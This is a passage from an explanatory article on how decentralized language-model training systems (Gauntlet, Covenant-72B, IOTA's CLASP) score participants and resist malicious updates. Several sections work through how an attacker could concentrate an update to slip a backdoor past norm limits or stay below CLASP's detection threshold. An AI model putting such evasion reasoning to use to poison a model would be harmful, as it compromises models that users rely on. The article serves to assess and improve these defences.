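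Participants therefore scale all selected updates to the same length before averaging. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the 15 highest-scoring updates then counted equally. Lidin and colleagues report that scaling greatly reduced the effect of Byzantine participants in practice, though they give no figures for this, and that it did not slow training in a simulation where everyone cooperated.

Even if all updates have equal length, an attacker can concentrate its update on a few parameters. In a simplified example, suppose 14 honest updates are spread evenly over all 1.2 billion parameters and agree on every sign. To outweigh them on a parameter, the attacker needs a value there more than 14 times an honest one. With an update of the same length, it can do this for 1/14² of the parameters, or about 6 million. This ignores the compression that participants apply to their updates, but it suggests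 that a backdoor confined to a small part of the model could get past the limit.

### Results from the 1.2-billion-parameter run

Training lasted 20,000 rounds, and it used about 200 GPUs, according to Learn Bittensor, a website about the network. Lidin and colleagues compared the finished model with one they had trained conventionally, using 15 simulated participants and the same number of rounds. The two models performed almost equally on three standard tests. On HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, both scored 51.0%.

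The comparison shows that training worked despite open participation, though it may have taken more data. The conventional model used 120 billion tokens, while the participants processed an estimated 100 to 200 billion. Lidin and colleagues had to estimate the participants' total because Gauntlet lets them change the training program and process as much text as they can. Lidin and colleagues see this freedom as an advantage over systems that check whether participants performed a prescribed calculation.

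They also simulated the rating with three participants. One processed twice the usual amount of data, one was three rounds behind and one was ordinary. The LossScores fluctuated strongly, but the ratings soon separated the three. The simulation tested whether the rating could detect extra effort and faults, but it didn't test whether the rating could detect malice because none of the participants was an attacker.

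Lidin and colleagues had earlier let participants' models differ somewhat. They often could not tell whether a difference in loss came from the update or from the models, and concluded that identical copies of the model are critical for comparing contributions. In networks where nodes average only with their neighbours, such as the ring of five, the models always differ, so Gauntlet would not work there without major changes.

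### Covenant-72B

Templar AI later became part of Covenant AI, which used Gauntlet to train a much larger model. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the run, which trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. In each round, participants trained for 20 minutes and spent another 70 seconds on average exchanging updates.

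Covenant AI made several changes to the scheme:

- The list had room for up to 20 participants instead of 15.
- Participants scaled updates relative to their median length.
- The average no longer passed through a sign, so some parameters could move further than others in one round.
- The portions of data could overlap, whereas in the earlier run each participant had its own.

On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round and the validator selected 16.9 of them, leaving out 7.5, or 31%. The validator could select at most 20 per round, so it had to leave out at least 4.4 on average even if every update was good, and the 31% is therefore not the share of malicious participants. At most 3.1 exclusions per round, on average, went beyond what the limit required. Covenant AI kept more participants active than it needed so that others could quickly replace those who dropped out.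 Lidin and colleagues mention failed checks, low quality and suspected copying as reasons for exclusion, but do not say how often each occurred.

At least 70 different accounts contributed to the model. Lidin and colleagues call this a lower bound on the number of participants because accounts can change owners. That holds only if few parties had several accounts at once, an abuse Gauntlet tries to prevent.

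Some honest participants may have lost points because validators failed. *Checkpoint-One*, Covenant AI's progress report on the run, describes validators that became unstable, for example because they ran out of memory. Participants who join late or fall behind rely on a validator's saved copy of the model, so a validator's failure could leave them out of sync with the current model, which Gauntlet penalizes. Covenant AI revised the reward rules during the run to reduce such problems, so the final result can't be credited to one fixed version of the scheme.

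The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 80.6% on HellaSwag. LLaMA-2-70B, a similarly sized model that Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as many tokens, scored 65.6% and 84.3%. Clark (2026) writes in *ImportAI 449*, a newsletter on AI research, that users would have been pleased with the finished model in 2023 or 2024. The scores make severe general damage by attackers unlikely, but they don't rule out a backdoor.

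### Scoring participants who hold part of a model

Gauntlet applies each update to a complete model, and every participant has to store one. IOTA, another system on Bittensor, divides the model by layers so that people with smaller computers can join. In *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)*, Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025) describe how each participant holds a few consecutive layers, receives numbers from a participant holding the preceding layers, processes those numbers and passes the result on. Only the last layers produce a prediction and a loss, so this loss reflects the work of everyone on the path.

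To divide responsibility among them, Quinque and colleagues propose a method called CLASP:

1. A central coordinator, the orchestrator, sends each text sample through the network on a random path, with one participant per layer.
2. It records the path and the final loss.
3. For each participant, a validator averages the losses of all samples that passed through it.
4. The validator looks for participants whose average is unusually high.

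A high CLASP value indicates harm. Quinque and colleagues liken CLASP to the Shapley value, but the simplest version of CLASP only compares averages. This works because the paths are random, so participants in the same layer have about the same mix of partners in the other layers.

Quinque and colleagues tested CLASP in a toy model with five layers and five participants in each. They trained no language model for this test. Instead, they drew losses at random around a mean of 4.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and raised both numbers by 10% whenever a malicious participant was on the path. With a single malicious participant, the expected averages are as follows:

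| Participant | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Malicious | 4.95 |
| Honest, same layer | 4.50 |
| Honest, other layers | 4.59 |

Honest participants in the other layers share a fifth of their samples with the malicious one, which raises their average by a fifth of 0.45. Those in the same layer never share a path with it, which is why they looked better than the rest in the toy model.

Quinque and colleagues expect real attacks to raise the loss by much more than 10%, but a careful attacker might raise it by much less. If the increase were 0.5%, the attacker's average would be only 0.018 above its layer's average. About 1,100 samples would have to pass through the attacker for this gap to equal three standard errors. If all five participants in a layer were malicious, every path would include one of them, and nobody's average would stand out.

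CLASP depends on correct loss reports, but the participants in the last layers compute the losses. Quinque and colleagues suggest spot checks, or requiring these participants to submit enough of their output for validators to recalculate the loss. They also assume that attackers in different layers don't coordinate.

The paper's summary describes CLASP as part of the reward system, but its introduction says that the first release of IOTA, planned for June 2025, would not include the method. The only published evidence for CLASP comes from the toy model. At a conference in September 2026, the IOTA team presented plans for a software development kit and a computing platform. A press release about the event, BrandingBuzz.Agency's *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026), does not mention CLASP.

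In the first release, a validator instead picks a participant in secret, repeats part of its training and compares the results. This check can expose a participant that skips or falsifies its calculations, but it requires everyone to follow the same procedure. It also can't expose a participant that correctly processes harmful input from someone else.

IOTA also checks for false averages, though not for poor training, when participants in the same layer merge their parameters. It divides the parameters into sections and has two participants average each section independently, with every participant sharing one section with every other. In an example with 50 participants, 10 of them dishonest, an honest participant would disagree with at most 10 others, while a dishonest one would disagree with at least 40. The dishonest participants stood out clearly in the results.

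### Why live runs give no detection rates

Detection and false positive rates can't be calculated for an open run because nobody knows which participants were malicious. An excluded participant may be an attacker, a free-rider, an honest person with a slow connection, or someone who ranked 21st when the list had 20 places. An attacker that passed every check looks like a good participant in the records.

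The absence of visible damage to Covenant-72B is also hard to interpret. An attacker inside the run needed eight expensive GPUs and had to compete with participants who were working for money, so there may have been few attackers. In that case, a weak defence would have produced the same result as a strong one.

Operators could get better evidence by joining their own run through ordinary accounts and sending updates they know to be harmful. They could then measure how many of these updates the validator excludes and how long it takes to exclude them. Testing on a separate copy of the model would avoid putting the real one at risk. Neither Gauntlet paper describes such a test.

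Almost everything known about these runs comes from the companies that operated them, which had a commercial interest in their success. Nobody appears to have published an independent audit. Outsiders can examine some of the evidence because Covenant AI released intermediate and final versions of its model and the blockchain records participants' scores, but neither source shows what participants intended. *Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models* (2026), a research agenda, cites Gauntlet as an example of how to reward useful work and penalize harmful updates, but lists real-time, Byzantine-robust attribution for mixed data streams as a problem for future research.

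### Who controls the scores

Even when anyone can join a run, only some parties control the scoring. On Bittensor, validators must deposit tokens that they can lose for behaving dishonestly, and the network combines their scores to determine payments. But in the 1.2-billion-parameter run, only the validator with the largest deposit supplied the list of selected participants and the saved copies of the model. Lidin and colleagues chose this arrangement for simplicity and say that later versions could decentralize both tasks. In IOTA, a central orchestrator assigns the layers, directs the samples and records the losses.

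Validators can report the scores that earn them the most instead of those that reflect participants' performance, a problem that *BT Consensus based Weights* examines. For example, a validator can copy another's scores to avoid evaluating participants itself, much as free-riders copy updates.

In April 2026, Covenant AI left Bittensor in a dispute over who controls the network. Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused Jacob Steeves, a co-founder of Bittensor and co-author of the Gauntlet paper, of controlling a supposedly decentralized network. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'*, Dare claimed that Steeves had suspended token payments to Covenant's projects and withdrawn support for their infrastructure on his own authority. BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* noted at the time that nobody had independently confirmed the accusations. If they are true, participants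 could have lost their rewards however well they scored. Dare said his team would continue its work on decentralized training outside Bittensor.
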